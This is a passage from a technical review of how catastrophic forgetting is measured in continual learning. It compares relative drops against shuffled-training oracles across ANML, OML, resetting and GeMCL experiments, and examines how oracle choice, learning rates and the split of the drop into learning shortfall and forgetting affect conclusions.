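The absolute gap ranks the methods differently. If the two ordinary networks ended at the guessing level of 0.17%, a relative drop of 99% puts their oracles near 17%, though rounding allows 11% to 33%. Their absolute gap would then be about 17 points, the same as one-layer OML's, and OML would look worst with a gap of 43 points. The ordinary networks had little accuracy to lose because they learned so little from one pass through 15 images per character, even with shuffling. The relative drop gives the more sensible ranking here because one-layer OML could still classify hundreds of characters at the end, while the ordinary networks could classify almost none.

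Javed and White had already published scores for a comparison of this kind in 2019, though they did not calculate the relative drops. On 50 characters, OML scored 75.1% on a shuffled stream and 64.7% in sequence, a relative drop of 14%. The relative drop for ordinary pretraining was 61%.

### From a drop to a claim about forgetting

Beaulieu and colleagues stated their assumption that "the primary difference between these treatments is the presence of catastrophic forgetting". If so, a smaller relative drop means less forgetting. They concluded that ANML was solving most of the forgetting problem on 600 characters, and later attributed the remaining 10% to forgetting without repeating the assumption.

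The design gives the assumption some support. The sequential copy and its oracle are meant to differ only in the order of the images, so it's reasonable to say that the order caused the drop. But the sequential copy may not have lost something it once knew, because it might have learned some characters badly in the first place. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (Babu, 2025) reports a small case of this with ANML on 20 Omniglot characters. ANML averaged 91.8% on the first 19 and only about 56% on the last, which it had just learned, so forgetting can't explain the low score. Babu attributes it to momentum in the training.

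In the 2020 paper's per-character test, ANML also did significantly better than chance on 99.3% of the 600 characters, including many it had not seen for thousands of updates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chance is only one in 600. OML passed the same test on 79.7% of characters, despite losing 70% of its interleaved accuracy.

Another result suggests that the last layer limited accuracy. The researchers stored the gated features of the training images and classified each test image by its five nearest neighbours among them. This reached 81.1%, 10 points above ANML's oracle. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its examples, so none can be overwritten. The frozen features evidently held more information than a last layer could extract in one pass, even with the images shuffled.

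### Resetting the output weights

In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of ANML were necessary. Three of the four researchers, including Frati, had worked on the original. The team rebuilt the method and repeated the 600-character test with three independently prepared networks, each on ten random sequences.

The new ANML reached 67.0%, slightly above the 2020 figure. A plain network with no gate, prepared with the same kind of meta-learning, reached 67.6%. Frati and colleagues credit Sara Pelivani with pointing out that the gating network was unnecessary.

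They then removed the step that gives a character random output weights before each practice round, which they call "zapping". They also tried simpler kinds of preparation, with and without it:

| Preparation | Without resetting | With resetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interleaved training | 42.0% | 56.4% |
| Alternating single-character and mixed training | 42.6% | 57.0% |
| Meta-learning, no gate | 42.2% | 67.6% |
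| ANML (meta-learning with gate) | 41.5% | 67.0% |

Without resetting, every kind of preparation gave about 42%, so meta-learning, which takes by far the most compute, did no better than ordinary training. Resetting alone added about 14 points to ordinary training, and meta-learning added about another 10, but only with resetting. Frati and colleagues describe resetting as responsible for most of the earlier improvements, which is fair, since it accounts for 14 of the 25 points by itself. But the best network trained without the compute-heavy backward pass through the updates reached only 57%, so their suggestion that one can match the earlier methods without that pass doesn't hold for this test.

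The result did hold for photographs. On 20 new classes of Mini-ImageNet, a small set of everyday images, the alternating method with resetting scored 30.2%, while the meta-learned network with resetting scored 23.3%.

Frati and colleagues suggest that resetting helps by preparing the network's features for new classes, though they did not test this directly. Just after a reset, the output weights are random, so the gradient adjusts the earlier layers' features to work with random output weights. The network is in the same situation whenever it starts learning a new character. After thousands of resets, its features should suit fresh output weights that have only a few examples to learn from. This explanation fits their finding that resetting also helps when the new classes arrive shuffled, where forgetting from the training order isn't an issue. Part of the benefit is therefore probably faster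 learning, and the rest is better retention.

Javed and White included the reset in OML mainly to keep the meta-learning gradients large, and considered it non-essential. Beaulieu and colleagues kept it in both ANML and their versions of OML, so their experiment could not show how much the reset mattered.

Resetting can't explain why ANML beat one-layer OML in 2020. The two differed in more than the gate. ANML had fewer convolutional layers, about twice as many trainable weights in the test, and normalization layers, which the researchers left out of OML because they hurt its performance. A bug in the original OML code also made its meta-learning gradients incorrect. With the bug fixed and a single trainable layer, OML matches ANML even though it has no gate. Beaulieu and colleagues had received OML code from Javed, so the bug may have lowered their OML scores too.

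The gate does affect ANML's features. A nearest-neighbour test on them gave 57% before gating and 81.1% after. But ANML's network had learned to rely on the gate, whereas a network trained without one learns features that don't need it.

ANML's high accuracy after 600 characters was therefore real, and other networks can reach it, but the original explanation was wrong about what they need. The 10% drop has been checked less. Frati and colleagues trained their interleaved versions for five passes through the data instead of one, so their baseline for measuring the drop is different.

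The 99% drop for ordinary pretraining looks less robust. With sequential training and no resetting or meta-learning, a pretrained network reached under 1% accuracy in 2020 but 42% in the 2023 experiment. The 2023 experiment trained only the network's last layer, which probably helped, as it had helped OML. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 version still reached 20.3% when every layer was trained. The architecture and tuning also differed. The 99% drop describes one particular pretrained network, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal result of pretraining.

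### ANML on photographs and sounds

Omniglot is easy in some ways, since the images are simple and two drawings of the same character look much alike. It is also small, with 32,000 images. *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle* (2024) replaced it with larger datasets because Omniglot leads to severe meta-overfitting, in which a network gets good at learning the classes it practised on but not new ones. One of the replacements, a collection of Chinese handwriting, has 3.9 million images.

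In *MetaCLBench*, Li, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested ANML on five other datasets, with up to 30 examples per class, and compared it with an ANML oracle. The table below shows the relative drops, calculated from their accuracies. The last column is for LifeLearner, which adds replay to ANML by storing compressed features of earlier examples.

| Dataset | New classes | ANML | ANML oracle | ANML's drop | LifeLearner's drop |
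|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 30 | 27.2% | 44.5% | 39% | −2% |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs) | 20 | 32.7% | 43.8% | 25% | 1% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 10 | 42.9% | 71.2% | 40% | 0% |
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds) | 5 | 59.6% | 71.0% | 16% | 8% |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 20 | 30.8% | 43.5% | 29% | 12% |

ANML's drops are all larger than its 10% on Omniglot, although the sequences are 20 to 120 times shorter. Some of the difference comes from the oracle's extra training, since this oracle trained for many passes until it stopped improving, while the 2020 oracle had one pass. The networks also practised on far fewer classes, between 5 and 70 instead of 963. Still, there's no sign that ANML's small drop carries over to harder material. Adding replay removes most of the drop on every dataset except the two sets of environmental noises.

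### Methods with no drop by design

Another line of work removes the forgetting from the last layer altogether. Banayeeanzade, Mirzaiezadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, argue that OML and ANML still forget a great deal, because training on one class changes the weights of all the others. Their method, GeMCL, uses meta-learning to prepare the feature layers and then freezes them, as ANML does. But instead of training a last layer, it stores a few statistics for each class. For feature $j$ and a class with $n$ examples, these are

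$$\bar z_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}, \qquad \bar\gamma_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ij}^2 ,$$

the average of the feature and the average of its square. Together they give the centre and spread of the class. The classifier assigns a new image to the class whose distribution fits it best.

In GeMCL, a new example changes only the statistics of its own class, and averages don't depend on the order of the examples, so sequential and interleaved training produce exactly the same classifier. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define immunity to forgetting as having the same accuracy and decision boundaries in both cases. A method that meets this definition always has a relative drop of zero from its own oracle. The drop would be zero even with a poor feature network, so judging whether GeMCL is any good requires an outside reference.

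In *Scaling few-shot spoken word classification with generative meta-continual learning*, Beyers, Ziki and van der Merwe (2026) taught GeMCL 1,000 spoken English words in steps of 25, with five recordings of each word. For comparison, at every step they trained a new classifier on all the words so far, on top of HuBERT, a speech model already trained on 960 hours of audio. GeMCL was ahead at every step below 450 words and behind at every step above 750, by about 2% at 1,000 words. Adding the words took GeMCL 0.06 hours of computing in total, against 124 hours for the retrained classifier.

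Since GeMCL cannot forget in this sense, the 2% must come from differences between the two systems, such as their features and training audio.

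## Which interleaved model is a fair reference?

GeMCL is an extreme case of a method that cannot be evaluated against its own oracle, and a milder version of this problem affects every method. Researchers can compare each method with its own oracle, which is the same method trained on shuffled data, or compare all methods with a common oracle, which is a single reference model. They also choose the oracle's training time, its learning rate, and which of its layers to train. These choices can change the relative drop by more than the differences between the methods.

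### Own and common oracles

Javed and White's 50-character experiment provides enough numbers to calculate the drop both ways. They trained three networks in a single pass through 15 images of each character. The first was pretrained in the ordinary way, and all its layers could change. The second had frozen pretrained features, and the third had frozen features from OML. Each network learned the characters with and without replay from a store of 200 images. For the oracles, they trained the same three networks on the images in shuffled order.

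| Network | Sequential | Own oracle | Drop from own oracle | Drop from common oracle (75.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.64% | 53.95% | 91% | 94% |
| Ordinary, with replay | 52.56% | 53.95% | 2.6% | 30% |
| Frozen pretrained features | 21.16% | 54.29% | 61% | 72% |
| Frozen pretrained features, with replay | 36.72% | 54.29% | 32% | 51% |
| OML | 64.72% | 75.12% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| OML, with replay | 68.16% | 75.12% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

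When each model is compared with its own oracle, the ordinary network with replay has the smallest drop, 2.6%. OML without replay drops by 13.8%, but it is 12 points more accurate at the end of the sequence. When both are compared with OML's oracle, the ordinary network's drop is 30%, more than twice OML's 13.8%.

The two drops are linked by a simple product:

$$1 - D_{\text{common}} = \frac{A_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{common}}}.$$

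For the ordinary network with replay, this is 0.974 × 0.718 = 0.70. Nearly all of the 30% shortfall comes from the second factor, because the network learns less well than OML even when the data are shuffled. Using a method's own oracle removes that factor, so it is the right choice for measuring how much accuracy the method loses because of the order of training. A common oracle keeps the factor and ranks methods exactly as their sequential accuracies do, since it divides them all by the same number.

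The oracle's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across ten runs. If the runs are independent, the 2.6% drop has a standard error of about 3.4 points and could easily be zero. Its difference from OML's 13.8% is about three standard errors, so the reversal is probably real. Strictly, the oracle should also have used replay, on a shuffled stream, because the method it is compared with uses replay. It would then have trained on many images more than once and would probably have scored above 53.95%.

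The reversal also does not hold on a longer sequence. With 100 characters arriving five at a time, the ordinary network with replay scored 24.32% against an oracle at 48.02%, a relative drop of 49%. OML without replay dropped 17%, so it does better under either oracle. Replay may have done so much worse because the 200 stored images were more than a quarter of the shorter stream but only 13% of the longer one.

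In the 600-character experiment, the choice of reference makes less difference. With ANML's 71% as the common oracle, the drop rises from 27% to 38% for one-layer OML and from 70% to 74% for OML, and the ranking stays the same.

A common oracle can also be a poor match for the methods it is used to judge. *KOPPA* (2023) presents a method that learns prompts, small trainable inputs that steer a large pretrained network. The method beat the joint reference by a large margin. The paper attributes this to the joint model, which was taken from an earlier method's code, had a completely different design from the prompt-based methods, and learned all the data as one big task. Part of the margin therefore comes from comparing two different architectures.

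### How long the oracle trains

Beaulieu and colleagues also trained their oracles for 20 passes instead of one, which raised ANML's oracle accuracy from 71% to 75.37%. Relative to this stronger oracle, sequential ANML drops by 11.57/75.37, or about 15%, instead of 10%.

The network trained from scratch gained far more, rising from very roughly 17% after one shuffled pass to 61.8% after 20. Its relative drop barely changes, because its sequential accuracy is under 1% and the drop is at least 98% whichever oracle we use, but the absolute gap grows from about 17 points to about 61.

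If the oracle's accuracy rises by 6%, the retained share $A_{\text{seq}}/A_{\text{oracle}}$ shrinks by a factor of 1.06. This barely changes a share that is already tiny, but it lowers ANML's from 90% to 85%. The choice of oracle therefore matters most for methods that forget little, which are the ones researchers most want to tell apart.

The one-pass oracle gets the same exposure to the data as the sequential network, so the gap between them is closer to a pure effect of order. The 20-pass oracle estimates what the network could learn from the 9,000 images with unlimited training, so its gap from the sequential network also includes the effect of seeing each image only once. A sequential run that matched the 20-pass oracle would go through each character's 15 images 20 times before moving on. It might well forget more than the one-pass sequential run did, since the harm from sequential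 training tends to grow with the time spent on each new task.

More training passes do not always make a better reference, either. After 20 passes, the from-scratch and pretrained networks classified about 99% of their training images correctly, but the pretrained one classified only 48.66% of the test images correctly. Beaulieu and colleagues attribute the low test scores to overfitting, a natural result of having 15 images per class. Overfitting lowers the oracle's test score, which makes the drop to sequential training look smaller.

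### Whose learning rate?

A sequential run often does best with a low learning rate, which limits the damage each new task does to earlier ones. The same rate can leave a shuffled run undertrained. In the earlier one-weight network with conflicting tasks, suppose the weight starts at 0 and trains for 50 steps on task A, then 50 on task B. At a rate of 0.1, it learns A completely and then forgets it completely. At 0.007, it gets halfway to the answer for A, loses half of that progress during B and ends at 0.25, the best any rate can achieve for this sequence. The interleaved network also takes 100 steps, alternating between A and B.

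| Learning rate | Sequential loss | Interleaved loss | Relative increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for both | 0.500 | 0.253 | 98% |
| 0.007 for both | 0.313 | 0.266 | 18% |
| 0.007 for sequential, 0.03 for interleaved | 0.313 | 0.250 | 25% |

The rows differ only in learning rate. The rate in the first row suits the oracle fairly well but is about the worst choice for the sequential network. The rate in the second row, 0.007, is too low for the oracle. Only the last row compares each network at its best learning rate.

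Published experiments differ in how they choose learning rates. Beaulieu and colleagues searched for the best rate at each sequence length but do not say whether they ran a separate search for the oracles. If ANML's oracle used the rate chosen for sequential training, its 71% accuracy may be too low and the 10% drop too small. In their main experiments, Javed and White tried ten rates between 0.3 and 0.00001 on five validation sequences and kept the best one for each method. Frati and colleagues tried seven rates and reported the best result for each configuration.

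### Which layers can change

Frati and colleagues tested the same prepared networks on 600 characters under three conditions. In two, training went through the characters in sequence, in a single pass, and updated either the last layer or every layer. In the third, training made five passes over shuffled images and updated every layer. The drops below are calculated from their accuracies, always with the shuffled run as the oracle.

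| Preparation | Shuffled, all layers, 5 passes | Sequential, last layer | Drop | Sequential, all layers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.0% | 42.0% | 39% | 20.3% | 71% |
| Ordinary, with resetting | 78.4% | 56.4% | 28% | 32.3% | 59% |
| Meta-learning with resetting, no gate | 77.8% | 67.6% | 13% | 40.3% | 48% |
| ANML | 78.2% | 67.0% | 14% | 25.3% | 68% |

The sequential run (67.0%) and the interleaved run (78.2%) differ in the layers that can change, the number of passes, the batch size and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), as well as in the order of the images. The 14% drop between them is therefore not clear evidence that the 10% drop from 2020 has been replicated, though the two figures are close. When the sequential run also trains every layer, ANML's drop is 68%.

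A user who freezes the features and learns characters as they arrive ends up within 14% of one who collects all the data first and then retrains the whole network, which is useful to know when choosing between the two procedures. However, the 14% doesn't measure the effect of order, and we can't tell whether it is too high or too low. The extra passes and trainable layers probably favour the shuffled run, which inflates the drop. But freezing the layers protects the sequential run from forgetting, which lowers the drop and makes the method look better. The 68% is closer to an effect of order, although the passes and the optimizer still don't match.

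A shuffled run with one trainable layer and one pass would answer the question for the first condition. The 2020 experiment had that design, so its 10% drop is still the best estimate for ANML, although the doubt about the learning rate remains.

A "relative drop" does not always involve an oracle. Beaulieu and colleagues report relative drops of 50.6% and 61.2% for versions of ANML with more trainable layers, but the reference is the normal ANML trained in sequence, which scores 63.8%. These percentages are therefore not comparable to the 10%.

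### Matching the compute

Interleaved and sequential runs can be matched on several measures of the amount of training, including samples processed and updates made. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the software that plans a self-driving car's path, compares sequential runs, which learn from seven groups of driving data in turn, with joint runs, which train on all seven shuffled together for 20 passes. Both process 8,278,780 samples, and they make nearly the same number of updates, with 32,340 in the joint runs and 32,420 in the sequential ones. They also share an optimizer, a peak learning rate and a batch size.

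Even so, the paper describes the joint runs as "neither order-only controls nor upper bounds", because the schedule and the number of updates change along with the order. This is a stricter standard than most papers apply. A difference of 80 updates in 32,000 can hardly matter, but the schedule might. Learning rates usually fall during training, and a single decline across joint training differs from a separate decline for each group in sequential training.

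In all four comparisons, the joint runs scored higher than the sequential ones in simulated driving, by 0.081 to 0.504. They recovered between about half and nearly all of what the sequential runs had lost relative to the starting model, but did not improve on that model. The order of training therefore explains much of the decline but not the lack of any gain. The result also depends on the test. When the test compared the planned path with a recorded one, joint training reduced one planner's error and increased another's.

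Another choice is whether to give the oracle all the data at once. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (Hess, Jha and colleagues, 2026) splits image datasets into four random chunks and trains two kinds of joint model. The offline model trains from scratch on all the data. The incremental model trains on chunk 1, then on chunks 1 and 2, and so on, keeping its weights between stages. The paper scores each network by freezing it and training a new linear classifier on its features with all the data.

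| Dataset and training | Sequential | Incremental joint | Offline joint | Drop from incremental | Drop from offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with labels | 64.64% | 74.29% | 75.18% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet-100, with labels | 78.27% | 82.75% | 83.68% | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| ImageNet-100, without labels (Barlow Twins) | 69.25% | 73.50% | 76.42% | 5.8% | 9.4% |

The offline model does better in every row, and Hess and colleagues attribute the gap to loss of plasticity, a network's tendency to learn less well after repeated training. The incremental model also loses plasticity, as a sequential network does, so it is the fairer reference for isolating the effect of training on the chunks separately. Someone who could retrain from scratch would care more about the offline model.

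Both joint models had the same number of updates as the sequential network. On CIFAR-100, each stage had 9,750 updates of 128 images, which is about 100 passes through the first chunk but only 25 through all four. With the more obvious design, a fixed number of passes at every stage, the joint model processes $1 + 2 + \dots + T$ tasks' worth of data for $T$ equal tasks, which is $(T+1)/2$ times as much as the sequential network. The factor is 2.5 for four chunks and would be about 300 for 600 characters.

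An incremental reference also has to finish training before it is tested. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on five tasks this way and tracked its accuracy on the first. Accuracy fell sharply whenever a new task was added, even though all the earlier data were still in the training set, and recovered later. A sequential network that looks good next to its reference just after a switch may do so only because the reference's accuracy has temporarily dropped.

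### Is the oracle an upper bound?

Many researchers treat joint training as an upper bound on performance. Beaulieu and colleagues describe their oracles this way, and *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) argues that continual learning can now reach this bound on text and image classification with large pretrained models.

A sequentially trained network can outperform an interleaved one. Interleaved training tries to minimise the average loss over the pooled training data, and if it found the exact minimum, no other schedule could give the same network a lower training loss. But real training stops after a limited number of updates, and researchers judge the result by test accuracy rather than training loss.

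In Javed and White's 50-character experiment, a replay method called MER, which also encourages updates for different examples to point in compatible directions, scored higher than shuffled training with all three networks. It scored 54.88% against 53.95% with the ordinary network, 76.00% against 75.12% with OML features, and 62.76% against 54.29% with frozen pretrained features. The first two differences are well within the noise, but the third, a drop of −16%, is clearly real. Javed and White attribute MER's higher scores to extra training, since it makes several updates for every new image while the shuffled network makes one. The proper comparison would be an oracle with the same number of updates. On the longer sequence of 100 characters, MER scored below shuffled training with all three networks, despite its extra updates.

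Extra updates may also explain why full replay scored above 1 on the per-step ratio of Hayes and colleagues.

A common oracle from a weaker method is even more likely to produce negative drops. Sequential ANML reaches 63.8%, which beats the from-scratch network after 20 shuffled passes, so the drop is −3%. Against the pretrained network's 20-pass oracle, the drop is −31%. These results show only that ANML is a better learner than the reference, not that learning characters one by one is good for a network.

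In other cases the data themselves give joint training no advantage. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) compares three sequences: ten kinds of photo whose appearance changes gradually from 2004 to 2014, five unrelated image datasets, and ten simulated robot tasks. Joint training had a large and growing advantage on the gradual sequence. On the other two, where the changes are sharp, it had no advantage and sometimes did worse. The cause is again conflict between tasks, because a joint network has to compromise while a sequential one can concentrate on the current task. The sequential network would lose this advantage in a final test on all the tasks, so the result depends on testing during the sequence.

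The training order can also carry information that shuffling destroys. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) tries to recover the hidden variables behind data whose distribution changes over time. Sequential training recovered one of these variables better than joint training did, although the two performed about equally well overall.

### Blocked practice in people

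For human learners, interleaving is sometimes the worse schedule. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had about 200 adults play a gardening game. Players saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, and chose which to plant in each of two gardens. Leafiness determined how well a tree grew in one garden, and branchiness did in the other. Players had to learn this from feedback.

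Each participant had 200 training trials per garden, either fully shuffled or in blocks of 2, 20 or 200 trials. Everyone then took the same test, with new trees, shuffled gardens and no feedback. The group that trained in blocks of 200 did best, beating the shuffled group by 0.47 standard deviations and the blocks-of-2 group by 0.80. It was ahead even on trials where the garden had just changed, although its members had experienced only one such change in training. Their choices suggested that they had learned two separate rules, while the shuffled group leaned more towards a single rule that mixed leafiness and branchiness.

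Flesch and colleagues trained standard deep networks on the same problem, and the networks forgot the first garden when training was blocked. Letting a network first learn, without labels, how the trees vary reduced the forgetting but did not remove it.

The evidence on people is mixed, however. Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving* that students in classrooms usually gain more from interleaved practice, even though blocked practice feels easier. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), one important factor is whether a short rule solves the task. People tend to do better with blocked practice if it does, and with interleaved practice if it doesn't.

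The same paper offers an explanation based on two ways a neural network can learn. Ordinary training changes the weights, and interleaving works better because blocked training causes catastrophic forgetting. In in-context learning, the network picks up the task from examples in its input, as a chatbot does from examples in a prompt. The weights don't change, so a later block cannot overwrite an earlier one. Networks learning this way did better with blocked examples, and so did large language models trained on ordinary text.

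Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, produced a blocking advantage in a network that does learn by changing weights. The network compared 16 imaginary people by popularity or by competence. The plain version learned both tasks from shuffled trials, but forgot the first when the tasks were trained in blocks. They then added a gate that opened one half of the hidden units for popularity and the other half for competence, which prevented the forgetting without harming shuffled training. When they made the gate slow, so that 90% of its previous setting carried over to the next trial, shuffled training became clearly worse, while blocked training hardly suffered because the gate rarely had to change.

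*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* uses a similar "sluggish" task signal to reproduce the human cost of interleaving.

A method's own oracle can be a misleading reference, as the slow gate shows. Slowing the gate did not improve the network's learning in blocks, but it lowered the accuracy of the network's own oracle, so the relative drop improved and even became negative. A method designed for sequential data can have a poor oracle for a similar reason, and a small drop from that oracle is then not evidence of a good method. Reporting the drop from a common oracle as well, or simply the interleaved and sequential accuracies, would reveal the problem.

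Training schedules can also fall between blocked and fully shuffled. Mayo and colleagues trained networks on two image tasks that alternated every 1 to 15 passes, with the same number of updates in each schedule, and the networks forgot more when they trained longer on each task before switching. Their "i.i.d." reference was only approximately interleaved, since every batch of 512 images came from a single task. They judged that switching after each batch caused essentially no forgetting, which is reasonable, but researchers should still report how thoroughly they shuffled the data.

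### What to report about an oracle

A reader can interpret a relative drop, or recalculate it with another reference, if the paper gives:

- the accuracy of the sequential network and of the oracle, with the spread across seeds
- whether the oracle is the same method on shuffled data or a common model, and whether a replay method's oracle also used replay
- the starting weights and the trainable layers of both
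- the number of passes, updates and images per update for both, and how the data were shuffled
- how the researchers chose each learning rate, and on which data
- whether the oracle saw all the data from the start or in stages, and whether its score comes from the last checkpoint or the best one.

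## What does the drop contain besides forgetting?

A sequential network can fall short of a well-matched oracle in two ways. It may learn a task well and later lose it, or it may never learn the task as well as the oracle did. Write $O_j$ for the oracle's accuracy on task $j$. As before, $a(j,j)$ is the sequential network's accuracy just after it learned the task, and $a(T,j)$ is its accuracy at the end. Then

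$$O_j - a(T,j) = \underbrace{\big(O_j - a(j,j)\big)}_{\text{learning shortfall}} + \underbrace{\big(a(j,j) - a(T,j)\big)}_{\text{retention forgetting}}.$$

The two $a(j,j)$ terms cancel, so the split is exact for any network. Averaging both sides over all $T$ tasks and dividing by the oracle's average accuracy gives the relative drop. (Researchers usually average retention forgetting over the first $T-1$ tasks, so the usual figure has to be multiplied by $(T-1)/T$ before the parts add up.)

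Suppose the oracle scores 80% on each of two tasks. Method X learns each task to 80%, but its score on task 1 falls to 40% while it trains on task 2. Method Y learns each task to only 60% but keeps what it learned.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Mean learning shortfall | Mean retention forgetting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80%, 80% | 40%, 80% | 0 points | 20 points | 25% |
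| Y | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% | 20 points | 0 points | 25% |

Both methods end at an average of 60% and a relative drop of 25%, but only X forgets.

Real methods differ in the same way. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) trained networks on the MNIST digits, two at a time, and tested them on all ten. They report final accuracy and average forgetting. Adding four fifths of the average forgetting to the final accuracy gives the average accuracy just after learning each task, because only the first four of the five tasks could be forgotten.

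| Method | Final accuracy | Retention forgetting | Just after learning (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 19.7% | 99.6 points | 99.4% |
| EWC | 19.8% | 99.5 points | 99.4% |
| Replay | 56.7% | 53.3 points | 99.3% |
| LwF (penalizes any change in the outputs) | 80.3% | 23.9 points | 99.4% |
| Spectral (penalizes only the output changes most likely to cause forgetting) | 77.9% | 11.3 points | 86.9% |

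Hidekel and Raviv's spectral method forgot less than half as much as LwF, but its final accuracy was no better because it had learned each new pair of digits to only about 87%. A comparison based on forgetting alone would clearly favor the spectral method.

A network that learns a task to 30% can lose at most 30 points on it, so poor learning limits how much it can forget. For this reason Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, measure the fall relative to the score just after learning. They also found that the setting controlling how far a network's internal features move during training affects the two parts of the gap in opposite directions. With CIFAR-10 images in shuffled order, more movement always lowered the test error. With the classes in sequence, the best results came at about a tenth of the maximum setting, and beyond that forgetting rose sharply.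 The best setting for the oracle is therefore a bad one for the sequential network, the same difficulty as with learning rates.

### Intransigence

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call the inability to learn a new task intransigence, and measure it for task $k$ as

$$I_k = a^*_k - a(k,k),$$

where $a^*_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference network trained on tasks 1 to $k$ together. They also used the MNIST digits in pairs. EWC forgot only 8 points on average, against 62 for a plain network. But its intransigence on the last pair was 77 points, against 29 for the plain network, and its average accuracy was only 55.8%. It had protected the old digits so firmly that it barely learned the new ones. When they stored ten images of each earlier digit for replay, EWC's intransigence fell to 22 points and its accuracy rose to 79.7%.

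In Hidekel and Raviv's experiment, EWC failed in the opposite way, learning every pair almost perfectly and then forgetting nearly everything. The two teams probably used penalties of different effective strength. Whatever the reason, a poor EWC result on this test can reflect either poor learning or forgetting.

Intransigence and the learning shortfall can both be negative, and with single-class tasks they usually are. A plain network that has just trained on one class scores 100% on it by always predicting that class. If the oracle scores 60%, the learning shortfall is −40 points. After the network trains on other classes, its score on that class falls to zero, so retention forgetting is 100 points. The two sum to the true gap of 60 points, but neither means much by itself, because the network didn't learn the class better than the oracle and had no real skill to lose.

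The effect also appears with larger tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks of ten classes, Chaudhry and colleagues' plain network had an intransigence of −6 points, and −30 when it replayed stored images. They interpret negative values as a sign that earlier tasks helped with later ones. A bias towards the newest classes is a simpler explanation here, since the two networks' average accuracies were 10.2% and 12.9%.

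There is a further complication. The reference for intransigence has trained on tasks 1 to $k$, while the oracle has trained on all $T$ tasks. In class-incremental learning, the oracle has to choose among more classes, so it usually scores lower on task $k$ than the reference does. Taking this into account gives a better split:

$$O_j - a(T,j) = I_j + \Big[\big(a(j,j) - a(T,j)\big) - \big(a^*_j - O_j\big)\Big].$$

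The term $a^*_j - O_j$ is the accuracy that even joint training loses on task $j$ as later tasks arrive. Suppose the reference scores 90% on a task, the oracle scores 75%, and the sequential network scores 85% just after training on the task and 60% at the end. The drop from the oracle to the final sequential network is 15 points. The simple split divides this into a learning shortfall of −10 points and forgetting of 25 points. The better split divides it into 5 points of intransigence and 10 points of forgetting beyond what joint training also loses. But the better split needs a separate joint run for every task.

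Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier score on a task instead of the score just after learning. If accuracy is 70% just after learning, then goes to 80%, 60%, and 50%, they count 30 points of forgetting instead of 20. This includes the loss of the temporary improvement, but the parts of the drop then add up to more than the drop itself.

### Classes that the network never compared

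Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and then rabbits from ducks. If it then has to choose among all four, it may be unable to tell a cat from a rabbit, because it never trained on both at the same time. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, call this task confusion. They object to calling it forgetting because the network never learned the distinction.

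They show that the loss of a classifier with $N$ classes equals the summed losses of a set of two-way classifiers, one for each pair of classes. Sequential training without stored data works only on pairs within the same task. If every task has $C$ classes, the share of pairs it leaves out is

$$\frac{N - C}{N - 1}.$$

For the four animals, this is 4 of 6 pairs, or 67%. For 100 classes in tasks of ten, it is 91%. For 600 characters learned one at a time, it is all 179,700 pairs, or 100%.

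Khademi Nori and Kim define catastrophic forgetting as a rise in the loss on pairs of classes within an old task. A task with a single class has no such pairs, so by this definition the 600-character experiment involved only confusion, not forgetting. This seems too narrow, because most people would say a network forgot if it could tell character 1 from character 2 just after learning both but not after learning 500 more. How much of the drop counts as forgetting therefore depends partly on the definition.

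Their main theorem states that a classifier trained to separate classes cannot reach the joint optimum by learning only within tasks, even if it forgets nothing. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that the within-task loss and the full loss are lowest at different weights. The size of the resulting accuracy gap in practice is an open question. It could be small if the features that separate cats from dogs also happen to separate cats from rabbits. In the same framework, a classifier that models each class separately can reach the optimum, provided it doesn't forget. GeMCL, which stores statistics for each class, is one such classifier.

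Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, measured the effect of not learning such features. They trained two versions of a replay method on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. One version compared every class with all the classes seen so far. The other compared classes only within their own task, so its features never had to separate classes from different tasks. The researchers then froze the features in both versions and refitted the output layer on stored images from every class. They ran each version with 20 stored images per class and with all the earlier data.

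| Tasks | All data, compared across tasks | All data, within tasks only | 20 images, compared across tasks | 20 images, within tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.8% | 56.6% | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| 20 | 67.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 26.8% |

With all the data available, leaving out the comparisons lowered the score by about 10 points for 10 tasks and 15 points for 20. Replaying only 20 images per class recovered about half of the loss. With 10 tasks, the gap between the best and worst versions is 32 points, so missing comparisons explain only about a third of it.

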